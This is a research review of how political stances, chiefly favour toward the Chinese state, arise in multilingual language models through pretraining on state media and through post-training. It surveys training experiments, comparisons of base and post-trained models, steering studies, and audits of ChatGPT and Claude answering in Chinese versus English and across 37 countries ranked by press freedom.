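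The effect also depended on the post-training that followed. When the researchers translated the general instructions into Chinese and repeated the experiment, the scripted news shifted the Chinese answers less. A developer who does more ordinary post-training in Chinese might therefore shrink the gap between its model's answers in different languages without considering politics.

The 80 percent figure is not a good estimate for commercial chatbots. Llama 2 was trained on the news last, and text from late in training tends to influence a model more. Commercial models are trained on state media mixed in with everything else. The experiment shows that state media can cause a language gap even when the developer has no political aim. Waight and colleagues rely on their other studies for evidence that it does so in products such as ChatGPT.

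### Why one stance spread evenly and the other did not

Model size is the easiest explanation to set aside. Waight and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and again found a large effect in Chinese and a weaker one in most other languages. Weeber and colleagues trained a model of the same family and size and found a shift that was even across languages. Both teams trained LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights, instead of the whole model. The two Llama experiments still differ in that Weeber and colleagues started from a version that Meta had already post-trained.

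The training stage is a more promising explanation. DPO trains a model to prefer one answer over another, which depends on what a statement means, while continued pretraining trains it to predict particular words. DPO may therefore change something that all languages use, and continued pretraining may change associations between Chinese words, but neither team looked inside the models to check. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) gives some indirect support. DPO made models' answers to general knowledge questions agree more across 12 languages, while ordinary training on sample answers helped only modestly. However, those models were trained on all 12 languages at once, and learning to give one correct answer in every language differs from carrying a political view from one language to another.

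In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) continued the pretraining of small multilingual models on Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian sentences from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran. They then tested the models in 13 languages on 237 items from the World Values Survey, an international poll. Depending on the setup, up to 43 percent of answers changed. The number and direction of the changes depended mainly on the test language. Answers in Farsi changed most, regardless of the training text.

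This pattern resembles the uneven spread from Chinese news, but on average only 14 percent of the changes were specific to one training language. For a given test language, mostly the same answers changed whether the model was trained on Korean or Russian text. This suggests that many of these answers were unstable and that almost any further training would have changed them. Choenni and colleagues also conclude that the content of the text may not have been the main cause. Their results are stronger evidence that some answers are unstable than that values transfer between languages.

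A stance can spread widely across languages without preference pairs, which counts against the training-stage explanation. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 3,000 invented documents encouraging compassion for animals. They then trained it on 5,000 English examples of either general assistance or computer programming, and tested it in English and in other languages including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Thai. The general-assistance examples lowered its compassion score by 23.8 points in English and 15.7 points in the other languages. The score had started lower outside English, so it fell by about two fifths in both cases.

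This training used sample answers with no rejected alternatives, and its effect still extended to languages very different from English. However, the general-assistance model also did much worse on the test's control questions, so part of the fall may reflect a general loss of ability. The experiment also measured how later training weakens a value, which may not work the same way as instilling one. Seawell and colleagues also report that an effect on general moral reasoning appeared in English and disappeared when they added Malay and Hindi. That claim is shaky, because the English difference between the two trained models was 25.5 points in one run and only 2.8 points in the run that included the other languages.

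Even if the training stage explains the contrast, a developer can also impose a view by training on documents written for that purpose. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) found that compassion for animals survived later training better when models learned it from documents than from instructions. A developer who wanted a lasting stance would therefore have reason to use documents, and a stance imposed with Chinese documents might produce the same language gap as ordinary Chinese news.

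The choice of languages could also explain the contrast, since the five Western languages are related to one another but not to Chinese. *MET* (2026), a study of training in moral reasoning, found that gains carried over more between similar languages than between similar cultures. Training in Chinese raised the Korean score by 0.8 points, while training in Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. Korean and Hindi have a similar word order, and training in either one raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. These changes are small. Korean and Hindi do not share a script, so shared tokens cannot fully explain the gains.

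A stance may also spread between unrelated languages. Weeber and colleagues cite Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025), who used English examples to reduce social bias in models. DPO also lowered the bias in other languages, with no systematic difference between Western and non-Western ones. Together with the animal-compassion results, this suggests that training in English can affect a model's answers in Chinese or Arabic. The even shift that Weeber and colleagues found may therefore not be limited to Western European languages.

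It is less clear that training in Chinese changes a model's answers in English as much as the reverse. Weeber and colleagues suggest that English, which makes up most of the training text, may act as a model's "first language" and dominate the others. Training in English would then change the model's answers in every language, while training in Chinese would mostly change its answers in Chinese. Weeber and colleagues trained only in English, and Waight and colleagues only on Chinese text, so neither team tested both directions.

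There is some evidence that training or adjusting a model in languages other than English can also affect its answers across languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models on reasoning tasks in each of eleven languages and tested them in all the others. English was often not the best language to train in, and for two Qwen models, training in Bengali helped performance in Chinese more than training in any other language did. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) used *steering*, which alters a model's internal signals while it writes, without changing its weights. Adjustments derived from Chinese examples of Chinese social values also shifted the answers in five test sets in other languages. Chinese can therefore influence other languages, at least for reasoning skills and temporary adjustments, but it is still unknown whether a political stance trained in through Chinese preferences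 would spread as widely.

The topics also differed. Writers in all five Western languages argue about taxes, welfare and policing, and a model can place a new sentence on a left–right scale it has already learned. Questions about Xi Jinping or the National People's Congress depend on particular names. A model trained on thousands of Chinese articles may associate praise with those names in Chinese characters, and much less with "Xi Jinping" in the Latin alphabet. That would produce the pattern Waight and colleagues found across scripts, and would have little to do with the difference between preferences and plain text.

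The language of the training text also does not determine what a model will favour. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared released models and found that Saiga, which developers had trained further on Russian text, rejected Russian disinformation more firmly than the average model. The study suggests that Saiga's Russian text included journalism and scholarship that contested the official account, but this explanation is only a guess because the study did not control the training.

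Part of the contrast may come from how the two studies measured their results. Weeber and colleagues tested whether average agreement with a limited set of statements differed between languages. Waight and colleagues counted how often a judge preferred one of two written answers, which can pick up a slight but consistent change of tone. Weeber and colleagues might also have found some unevenness if they had scored their German and English texts this way.

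Of these explanations, the evidence is clearest against model size. It also gives some reason to doubt that distance between languages limits the spread of English training. The effects of training stage, direction of training and topic can't yet be separated, because the one stance that spread evenly came from English preferences about general policy, while the one that spread unevenly came from Chinese text about the Chinese state.

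### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the effects of topic, training language and kind of training by starting from one base model and varying each independently. They would collect a set of articles about China's government and another about, say, tax policy, each in Chinese and in English translation. From every article they would also write preference pairs in which the preferred answer states the article's view and the rejected answer opposes it. They would train eight models, each on one topic, in one language, and on either the articles or the preference pairs. They would then give all eight the same neutral post-training and test them in Chinese, English, German, Japanese and Vietnamese.

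The useful quantity is how much of the change carries over:

*R* = change in stance in the test language / change in stance in the training language

If training in English moves a model's English answers by 0.5 on some scale and its Chinese answers by 0.4, *R* is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The researchers should stop each run once the answers in the training language have moved by a fixed amount. Otherwise, they might mistake the effect of more training for better transfer.

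If the kind of training determines how well a position spreads, *R* should be close to 1 for models trained on preference pairs and much lower for models trained on articles, whichever language they are trained in and on both topics. If English has a special role, *R* should be high for every model trained in English and low for those trained in Chinese. If names are responsible, the tax stance should spread well even from Chinese articles, while the stance on China's government should spread poorly even from Chinese preference pairs. If distance between languages matters, *R* should be higher from English to German than from English to Chinese, whatever the training. More than one of these explanations could be true, and a design that includes every combination of training type, language and topic would show how they interact.

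Each model would need a control model trained on neutral text in the same language and by the same method, because Choenni and colleagues' results show that some answers change after almost any training. The researchers could use the controls to count those answers. They would also have to check which language each model replies in, because if a model answers Hindi questions in English, its "Hindi" stance will look like its English one. When Seawell and colleagues asked questions in Hindi, the model trained on programming replied in Hindi 60 percent of the time, and the model trained on general assistance did so only 23 percent of the time.

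Researchers could repeat the test with a government whose press uses the Latin alphabet, which would separate the effect of state control from that of the Chinese script. Most of the materials already exist. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages. The test also needs little computing power, since Waight and colleagues chose a model that fits on a single graphics processor.

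The model trained in Chinese on preferences about China's government is the most important of the eight for an auditor, because a Chinese developer carrying out a legal mandate could well train its model this way. How far the stance spread to English would show whether a difference between a model's Chinese and English answers is evidence against such a mandate.

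## Models compared before and after post-training

When a developer publishes both a base model and its post-trained version, outsiders can compare them to find out at which stage a stance appeared. A stance already present in the base model came from pretraining, while one found only in the post-trained version came from post-training, whether or not the developer intended it. Two teams made this comparison in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. Bladon and Bent, whose Qwen 2.5 and Mistral results are discussed above, concluded that preferences between countries arise in post-training. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, concluded that pretraining causes models to treat parties unequally and that post-training hardly changes this.

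### Preferences between countries

Bladon and Bent compared seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. Three pairs came from Western companies (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu). The researchers wrote 79 short accounts of incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries. They asked each model to choose which country, A or B, had acted more justifiably, and then which had acted less justifiably. They also swapped the order of the countries and averaged the results to cancel out any habit of answering "A". Their main figures use the 31 accounts for which the two questions usually produced opposite answers, as they should if a model really prefers one country.

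Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved furthest. Its score for China in English rose from −0.15 in the base model to the +2.91 mentioned earlier, so post-training multiplied the odds of choosing China by about 21. The paper's abstract gives 18, which is the odds after post-training, not the factor by which they changed. The three Western models moved away from China by 0.72 to 2.04. The Baichuan and Zhipu models moved towards China, and 01.AI's model, Yi, moved slightly away.

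Six of the seven models therefore moved towards their developer's side, but a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in eight. Two of the base models' scores are also doubtful. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.0004, so its score means little. Zhipu's base model scored −1.47, far from the others, and the researchers suspect that it had already seen instruction data. Four of the other five models moved in the expected direction. The general claim about developers' home countries is weak, and the evidence for an effect of post-training comes mostly from Qwen.

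Post-training also makes models more decisive, which could turn a slight preference into a strong one. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on a different task, predicting how groups of people would label text, and found more bias and much less variation after post-training. This effect could explain the results for the Western models in Bladon and Bent's study, whose base versions already scored slightly below zero for China. It can't explain Qwen's result, because amplifying its base score of −0.15 would have made the model less favourable to China. Even the top of the margin of error, +0.04, would have had to grow about seventyfold to reach the post-trained score.

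Qwen's preference was, surprisingly, as strong in accounts of routine matters such as trade and airspace (+3.09) as in accounts of sovereignty and other charged subjects (+3.10). The accounts left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang. With invented countries, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. A broad slant in the post-training examples might produce a preference for Zhaodong, but a mandate to protect particular subjects would not obviously do so. Bladon and Bent say their data cannot show whether Qwen's preference was a deliberate target or a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness.

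The forced choice also overstates the preference a user would see. When Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its score fell to +0.84, and its actual choices barely favoured China because it usually picked option B, whichever country that was.

The study's results do not seem to support its title, which says that the language of the prompt amplifies the bias from post-training. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. If each direction were equally likely, all seven would lean the same way only once in 64 times. Without the doubtful Mistral and Zhipu base models, the average gap falls to 0.17, though the other five are all still more favourable in Chinese. After post-training, only five of the seven models were more favourable to China in Chinese, and the average gap had not grown by more than chance could explain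 (*p* = 0.66).

The simplest reading is that post-training gave Qwen its overall preference, while a small language gap already existed in the base models, as we would expect if the gap came from the pretraining data. However, the Chinese translations imitated the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, so part of the gap may come from style rather than language.

### How probable a model finds a party's words

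Lerner and Yvon did not ask their models anything. They measured *perplexity*, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text. Suppose a text has four words, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 as it reaches each one. Taking −log₂ of each probability gives 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, an average of 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to this average:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ *p*) = 2² = 4

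On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If another text's words get probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/8, the average is 3 bits and the perplexity is 8. Lower perplexity means the model gave the text a higher probability.

On this view, a model that is fair to parties should assign equal probability to their texts. Lerner and Yvon tested five pairs of models: Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. The texts were party manifestos, debates in national parliaments, and 23,386 sentences from the European Parliament in 2009–2011, each in 21 languages. Together, the three sources cover 37 languages.

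For the manifestos, the researchers ranked five party families in each of ten languages by the probability a model assigned to their texts, giving 4 points to the highest and 0 to the lowest. Under a fair model, every family would average 2. Social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalists 0.4 to 0.8. In the European Parliament results for the smaller Llama model, the order of the groups changed little with post-training.

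| Group in the European Parliament | Perplexity, base model | Perplexity, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 25.1 | 29.8 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 25.2 | 30.0 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic right) | 25.4 | 30.1 |
| United Left | 27.7 | 32.8 |
| Liberals | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| Greens | 30.1 | 36.0 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 30.2 | 35.9 |
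| Non-attached members | 30.8 | 36.9 |

Across the eight groups, perplexities before and after post-training had a correlation of 0.99 in the Qwen and Llama models and 0.97 in Gemma. This is the main evidence that post-training changes little. But a correlation is unaffected by a change that is proportional across all groups. If post-training halved every probability in the example above, the two perplexities would double to 8 and 16, and the correlation would be perfect over any number of texts. Gemma changed in a similar way. Its perplexity rose from 36.5 to 157.3 on the Socialists and from 45.1 to 210.5 on the non-attached members. The ranking of the groups stayed the same, but the gap between these two grew from 24 percent to 34 percent.

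The researchers also compared perplexity with the quality of the post-trained models' translations, which they had scored in an earlier study of 420 language pairs. Groups whose speeches had low probability under the base model tended to get worse translations. On COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, the rank correlations ranged from −0.43 to −0.88 when the base model was given only the text. They were stronger, from −0.64 to −0.95, when it was also given the sentence to be translated. With only eight groups, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.74 in magnitude to be statistically significant by the usual standard. When the base models were given only the text, the correlation reached that level for just the two Qwen models.

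### Whether the two results conflict

A model can assign a sentence high probability without agreeing with it when asked. A model trained on thousands of identical communiqués will predict the next one almost word for word, but may still describe it as propaganda. Lerner and Yvon cite early tests in which ChatGPT's answers to German and Dutch voting questionnaires matched the programmes of socialist and green parties. In their own experiments, however, the Green group's speeches were among the less probable ones, while a Eurosceptic group's speeches were almost as probable as those of the two largest groups. Perplexity may reflect how conventional a group's language is, or how often similar speeches appear in the training text, as much as any political sympathy.

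The two teams also measured different behaviour. Lerner and Yvon gave the post-trained models plain text rather than conversations. Post-training mostly changes how a model answers a user, so a stance added to those answers might have little effect on how the model predicts parliamentary text. Bladon and Bent used the conversation format, where such a stance should appear. The studies have no model in common, and Lerner and Yvon studied European parties while Bladon and Bent studied countries. Both findings could be true of a single model, which might translate nationalists badly because of its pretraining and favour China because of its post-training.

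The conflict is therefore between the conclusions, which are both broader than their measures support. Bladon and Bent's result does not show that political bias in general begins in post-training, since *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) found that two Qwen3 base models were already more accurate on economic questions whose true answer favoured government intervention than on those whose true answer favoured markets. Lerner and Yvon's result also does not show that post-training leaves stances unchanged. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises earlier work that found base models fairly neutral politically and post-trained models further left, although the pretraining data already contained political leanings.

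Pretraining may supply a model's durable preferences and post-training its superficial ones. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested successive stages of Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developer publishes every stage, on 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They counted a preference as deep if it usually persisted when they put the question in everyday situations. The share of deep preferences rose only from 9.8 percent in the base model to 12.6 percent in the final one, while the share of shallow preferences rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent. Qwen's preference for China doesn't fit this pattern, because it was absent from the base model and survived three rewordings of the question. Arbitrary choices may be a poor guide to political preferences, which developers have far more reason to change in post-training.

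### Putting questions to a base model

Bladon and Bent's comparison assumes that a base model's answers to a questionnaire are meaningful, but the model may simply continue a list of options with a letter unrelated to the question. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, tested this with questions from the European Values Study, a long-running survey, that human translators had already put into eight languages. They asked each question in 5,760 versions, covering every order of the five answers, all eight languages, and small changes such as numbers instead of letters. More than thirty models answered the first ten questions.

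The base Llama 3.1 70B model gave its most common answer in 27.6 percent of the versions of a question, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. The post-trained model did so in 62.7 percent. The researchers also measured how much knowing the order of the options or the language reduced uncertainty about the answer, a quantity called mutual information. The base model mostly followed the order of the options, which removed 0.93 bits of uncertainty, while language removed only 0.015. For the post-trained model, order removed 0.20 bits and language 0.24.

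Averaging over both orders, as Bladon and Bent did, does not solve this problem. It cancels the preference for a letter, but a model that ignores the content will then score close to zero, and this "neutral" score would only mean that the question had no effect. Bladon and Bent found this with the base version of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which gave almost the same scores for "more justifiably" as for "less justifiably", so they left DeepSeek out of the study.

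The objection is weaker for Qwen 2.5 7B, the model in which Bladon and Bent found the largest shift. In tests by Labat and colleagues, the base model gave its most common answer in 35.7 percent of the versions and the post-trained model in 42.3 percent. When the researchers merged the answers into agree, neutral and disagree, the base model was slightly more consistent, at 65.6 percent against 64.2 percent. It is hard to dismiss the base model as unable to answer while accepting the post-trained model's answers. Bladon and Bent still allow that base models may have preferences that their questions did not bring out.

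Asking for free-text answers avoids giving the model a list of options. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) added the word "Response:" after each of 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion, and let base models continue. GPT-4o then judged whether each of five replies to a question supported the subject, opposed it or was neutral. The researchers post-trained four Llama and Qwen base models themselves and repeated the questions during training to see when a stance changed.

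Most of the change came early in training on sample answers. When Llama 3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, the probability of a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. On Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, neutrality hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 0.15. Later preference training usually changed less, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets tend to take the same position. Preference training did shift the models when the researchers built pairs with opposite positions. This agrees with what Weeber and colleagues found when they trained models on opposed answers about party manifestos.

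These experiments also show how a model can pick up a stance in post-training without its developer imposing it. The WildChat answers came from OpenAI's model, which tended to avoid taking sides. A developer who trained a model on these answers only to teach it to hold a conversation would also pass on that neutrality without choosing it. Qwen's shift could have happened in a similar way.

Pretraining and post-training are not fully separate either. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Alibaba used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter the pretraining text of Qwen 2.5 and to write some of it. A stance from one model's post-training can thus enter the next model's pretraining. If that happened here, the effect on the model's stance on China must have been small, since the Qwen 2.5 base model was still close to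 neutral.

### Languages disagree on some questions only

Labat and colleagues used 24 questions to examine more closely the seven models that were consistent enough, all of which had gone through post-training. They asked whether a model behaves like a polyglot, with the same opinions in every language, or like a crowd of monolingual speakers, and found that it depends on the question.

All seven models mostly disagreed, in all eight languages, that men have more right than women to jobs when jobs are scarce. They were nearly as uniform in accepting same-sex parents and supporting taxes to protect the environment. Answers to other questions about work and family varied more by language. The largest Qwen 2.5 model mostly agreed in three languages that people need a job to develop their talents, was neutral in four and disagreed in one. Answers were similarly split on whether adults have a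 duty to care for ailing parents, whether work should come before leisure and whether having children is a duty to society.

Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain the difference. Guidelines for answer raters commonly require harmless replies, and a reply that disparages women or gay parents would violate them in any language. Few guidelines are likely to cover whether work comes before leisure, so the model's answer to that question would reflect its training text in each language. This pattern would be expected if post-training has a similar effect across languages while priors from the training data differ between them.

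The same pattern could arise without post-training if European web text mostly agrees about women's right to work and disagrees about duties to parents. The base model results don't settle whether post-training caused it. In the largest Qwen 2.5 model, on the ten questions that all models answered, knowing the language removed 0.07 bits of uncertainty about the answer before post-training and 0.38 bits after it. Post-training may have created most of the gap between languages, or differences may already have existed but been hidden because the order of the options dominated the base model's answers.

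An auditor can still suspect specific training when a model gives the same answer in every language on one contested question but different answers on comparable questions. The strength of this evidence depends on how comparable the questions are, since text in all those languages may simply agree on the first one.

### Political directions inside the model

A stance trained into a model through one language should spread further to other languages if the model uses the same internal representation of "left" and "right" in all of them. Several studies have looked for such a shared representation, mostly by steering models as they generate text.

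Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested seven post-trained models on the Political Compass in 14 languages. They steered only Llama 3.1 8B, and in only five languages. They first had it process 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English and recorded the signals in its attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one word to another. In the most informative head, a simple classifier told the two kinds of text apart with 90 percent accuracy. For each head, they used the difference between the average liberal signal and the average conservative signal as a direction. To steer the model, they added these directions to 256 heads while it answered the test's 62 statements.

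The directions came from English alone, but they also shifted the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This would not happen if the representations of politics in each language were unrelated. But when the researchers steered the Turkish answers towards the liberal side at medium strength, the number of unusable replies rose from fewer than one to about 33 of the 62. In English the number never exceeded two on average, and Slovenian also had almost no unusable replies at that strength. Since the direction turned about half of the Turkish answers into nonsense, it evidently affects more than political opinion in that language.

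Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, argue that political directions differ between languages and that steering fails when they are treated as the same. Their method rotates the internal signals of each language to match the English ones as closely as possible, then applies a common direction. They steered two models with 7 billion weights each, Mistral and DeepSeek, and report more even results than with separate directions for each language, especially in Asian languages.

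Their scores for 32 languages run from −10 (left and libertarian) to +10 (right and authoritarian). Steering moved Zulu from 2.62 to 0.90 and Portuguese from −2.49 to −0.78, and most other languages also ended at about a third of their original score. A push in a single political direction would have moved Zulu and Portuguese the same way, but Zulu moved left and Portuguese moved right, so the method seems to have weakened opinions in general. The researchers also took their steering directions from statements in the Political Compass, the same questionnaire they used to test the models, so the success may not extend to other political questions.

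The two steering studies disagree less than they seem to. A rotation can match two languages only if their signals already have a similar internal arrangement, so Nadeem and colleagues' results also require some common structure. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) supports this with evidence from models' answers. It gave models political personas in 14 languages and found that the language often moved a persona's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the compass but rarely changed the order of the personas. Lerner and Yvon's party rankings, which were similar across languages, are also consistent with a common structure. Most likely, the languages largely share one political scale, but each has its own starting point on it.

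This would explain how an imposed stance can leave the gap between languages unchanged. Suppose a base model scores 0.1 in English and 0.3 in Chinese on some question, and its developer then trains in a stance that adds 1.0 in every language. The finished model scores 1.1 and 1.3, so the gap is still 0.2. Subtracting one language's score from the other's removes what the developer added and leaves only the data prior. The auditor would have to compare the model with its base version, or with another developer's model, to detect the imposed stance.

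Neither steering study trained a stance into a model, and both worked with broad political directions rather than a particular government's views. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3 that it links to agreement with Chinese government positions. It tested how these features affect the models' answers to 30 questions on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom. Its published examples are all in English. Researchers could ask the same questions in Chinese and Farsi and check whether the same feature becomes active, which would show directly whether the model represents the stance in one place or several.

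## Commercial models asked the same question in different languages

OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither the base models nor the training data behind ChatGPT and Claude, so outsiders cannot compare these products before and after post-training. Waight and colleagues instead ran six studies to trace how text from Chinese newspapers might influence commercial chatbots' answers. One was the training experiment described earlier, in which state-scripted news made a small model's Chinese answers more favourable to Beijing. In the other five, they looked for the same kind of text in training data and for the same effect in commercial chatbots.

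### State media in the training text

The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles that some of the researchers had traced in earlier work to scripts from the central government. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared both collections with CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web pages, which has about 189 million documents in Chinese.

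To find copied text, they scored the overlap between two documents from 0, when no sequence of five words appears in both, to 1, when both contain the same sequences. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample by hand. Among the weakest matches, which scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant thought that in 85.6 percent of pairs one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant thought this was true of 94.8 percent.

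About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text, matched state wording. That is roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts state wording wherever it appears and Wikipedia only on its own site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to 12. Documents mentioning football or the weather matched state wording at about the overall rate, while those mentioning political leaders and institutions matched at rates from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword.

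Most of the matching documents share passages with a state article but aren't reprints of it, and many are web pages that combine several unrelated items. Only 12 percent come from a known government or news site, so official wording seems to reach the dataset mainly through other sites that repeat it.

This may explain why *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found a much lower figure for Chinese. It identified state media by web address in two large public training datasets, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, where state outlets supplied only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages. Twelve percent of 1.64 is also about 0.2. The close match is partly luck, since the datasets and lists of outlets differ, but counting by address will miss most of the state media text that has spread to other sites.

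Even a count by address gives high figures for smaller languages, with state outlets supplying 7.8 percent of Belarusian pages, 8.3 percent of Turkmen pages and 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages. "State media" here includes editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC, and such outlets account for all of the 7.7 percent in Nynorsk, the less common written form of Norwegian. Outlets labelled "controlled" also differ in whom they favour. The label covers the American agency behind Radio Free Asia, whose reporting Beijing would be unlikely to want as training text.

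English web pages also include state media. Controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Much of the late rise came from independent broadcasters blocking web crawlers while controlled outlets still allowed them. The study applied its 2025 labels to every year; with the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent. But state media, controlled and independent together, made up only 0.19 percent of all English pages in 2025, so English is a reasonable, if imperfect, baseline for comparison.

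None of this shows what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on. Waight and colleagues tested that indirectly, by checking whether commercial models had memorised official phrases. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and a similar number typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and asked it to continue. They counted a continuation as memorised if fewer than about four in ten characters had to be changed to match the real ending.

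The five models tested, from the GPT and Claude families, completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. They had very probably seen the state phrases in training rather than guessing them, since the researchers estimated that these were less predictable than the ordinary phrases. A model's answers may still contradict a slogan it has memorised, because it could have learned the slogan from articles that quote it critically.

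### The same questions in Chinese and English

If this text influences commercial models as it influenced the small one, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese. In November 2023 the researchers asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, 70 questions about China and 191 about other subjects, each in both languages. They had preregistered the design. Nine research assistants then read the answers in pairs and chose the one in each pair that reflected better on the country, leader or institution in question.

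The assistants did not know which language each answer came from, because the researchers had translated every answer and showed both answers in a pair in the same language. They chose Chinese or English at random for each pair, so any stiffness from translation affected both sides. The assistants picked the originally Chinese answer 75.3 percent of the time on questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time on the control topics, which is no better than guessing. The difference is 22.5 percentage points. Like the win rates in the training experiment, it does not measure how much warmer the Chinese answers were.

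The researchers repeated the comparison on four models, with language models as judges. The judges chose the Chinese answer about China in 72.6 percent of cases for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for the larger GPT-4o. For Anthropic's models, the figures were 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. Larger models may follow the text of each language more closely, though two pairs of models can't establish a trend. Using a sample of human judgements to correct for the judges' errors barely changed the estimates.

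Overall, answers about Britain and the United States were not clearly more favourable in one language than in another. For Russia and North Korea, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 53.5 to 77.8 percent of cases, depending on the model. The researchers note elsewhere in the paper that Chinese state media also help to justify other authoritarian governments, which could explain this result. A referee pointed out that GPT-4o was also warmer about the United States in Chinese, which is harder to explain this way. The researchers replied that GPT-4o might simply write more warmly about politics in Chinese, and that they rely on the differences between countries.

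Political scientists wrote these questions. To test whether ordinary users would see the same gap, the team also tested the models on 822 real prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again answered more favourably in Chinese.

Such prompts are fairly rare. The researchers estimate that about 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat opened with a request about Chinese politics. Of the 98 such requests they read closely, 46 were for a piece of writing, often for school or work, and only 29 were for information or an opinion. The slant may therefore reach more people through essays and reports than through direct answers, and readers of an essay would not know that a chatbot had written it. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations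 in exchange for free access, so they may not be typical.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

A gap between Chinese and English could reflect something peculiar to China. Waight and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language. Under this rule, most text in each language probably comes from a single country's press. The list includes Iceland and Turkmenistan but not Russia or any Arab state.

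They wrote 6,051 prompts, 4,941 about these countries (roughly 134 each) and the rest about the United States and China. The same four models each answered in English and in the national language, and a judge model chose the answer more favourable to the country. The researchers then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, in which Reporters Without Borders scores countries from 0 to 100.

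The lower a country's press freedom, the more often the models gave the more favourable answer in that country's own language. In the freest countries, the Claude models showed hardly any difference between the languages, and the GPT models were if anything slightly more critical in the national language. The pattern held for five other measures of media freedom. It was weakest for a measure of the government's technical ability to censor the internet. The researchers had expected this because a country such as Haiti has limited media freedom even though its government has little of that ability.

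Press freedom is correlated with many other factors. For example, in several of the countries with the least press freedom, people speak languages with little text on the web, and a model might write blandly in a language it handles poorly. But that blandness should also soften its answers about the United States, and the pattern was largely absent from those answers. Answers about political leaders differed much less than answers about countries or institutions, especially in the Claude models. The researchers attribute this to Claude's reluctance to judge politicians. Their list of leaders also included opposition figures for most countries, so praise for a leader was not always praise for the government.

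The results could also depend on using English as the comparison language. The team tested this with a smaller sample of prompts, replacing English first with Spanish and then with Chinese. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the comparison language.

### The audits repeated on newer models

The team ran these audits between November 2023 and February 2025, on models that their developers have since replaced. For publication in May 2026, the team repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the 37-country audit on the newest models available, and put the results on a companion website. The site's *Model Audit* page describes a panel of six judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2. This improves on the original setup, in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus each judged their own answers and those of a sibling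 model.

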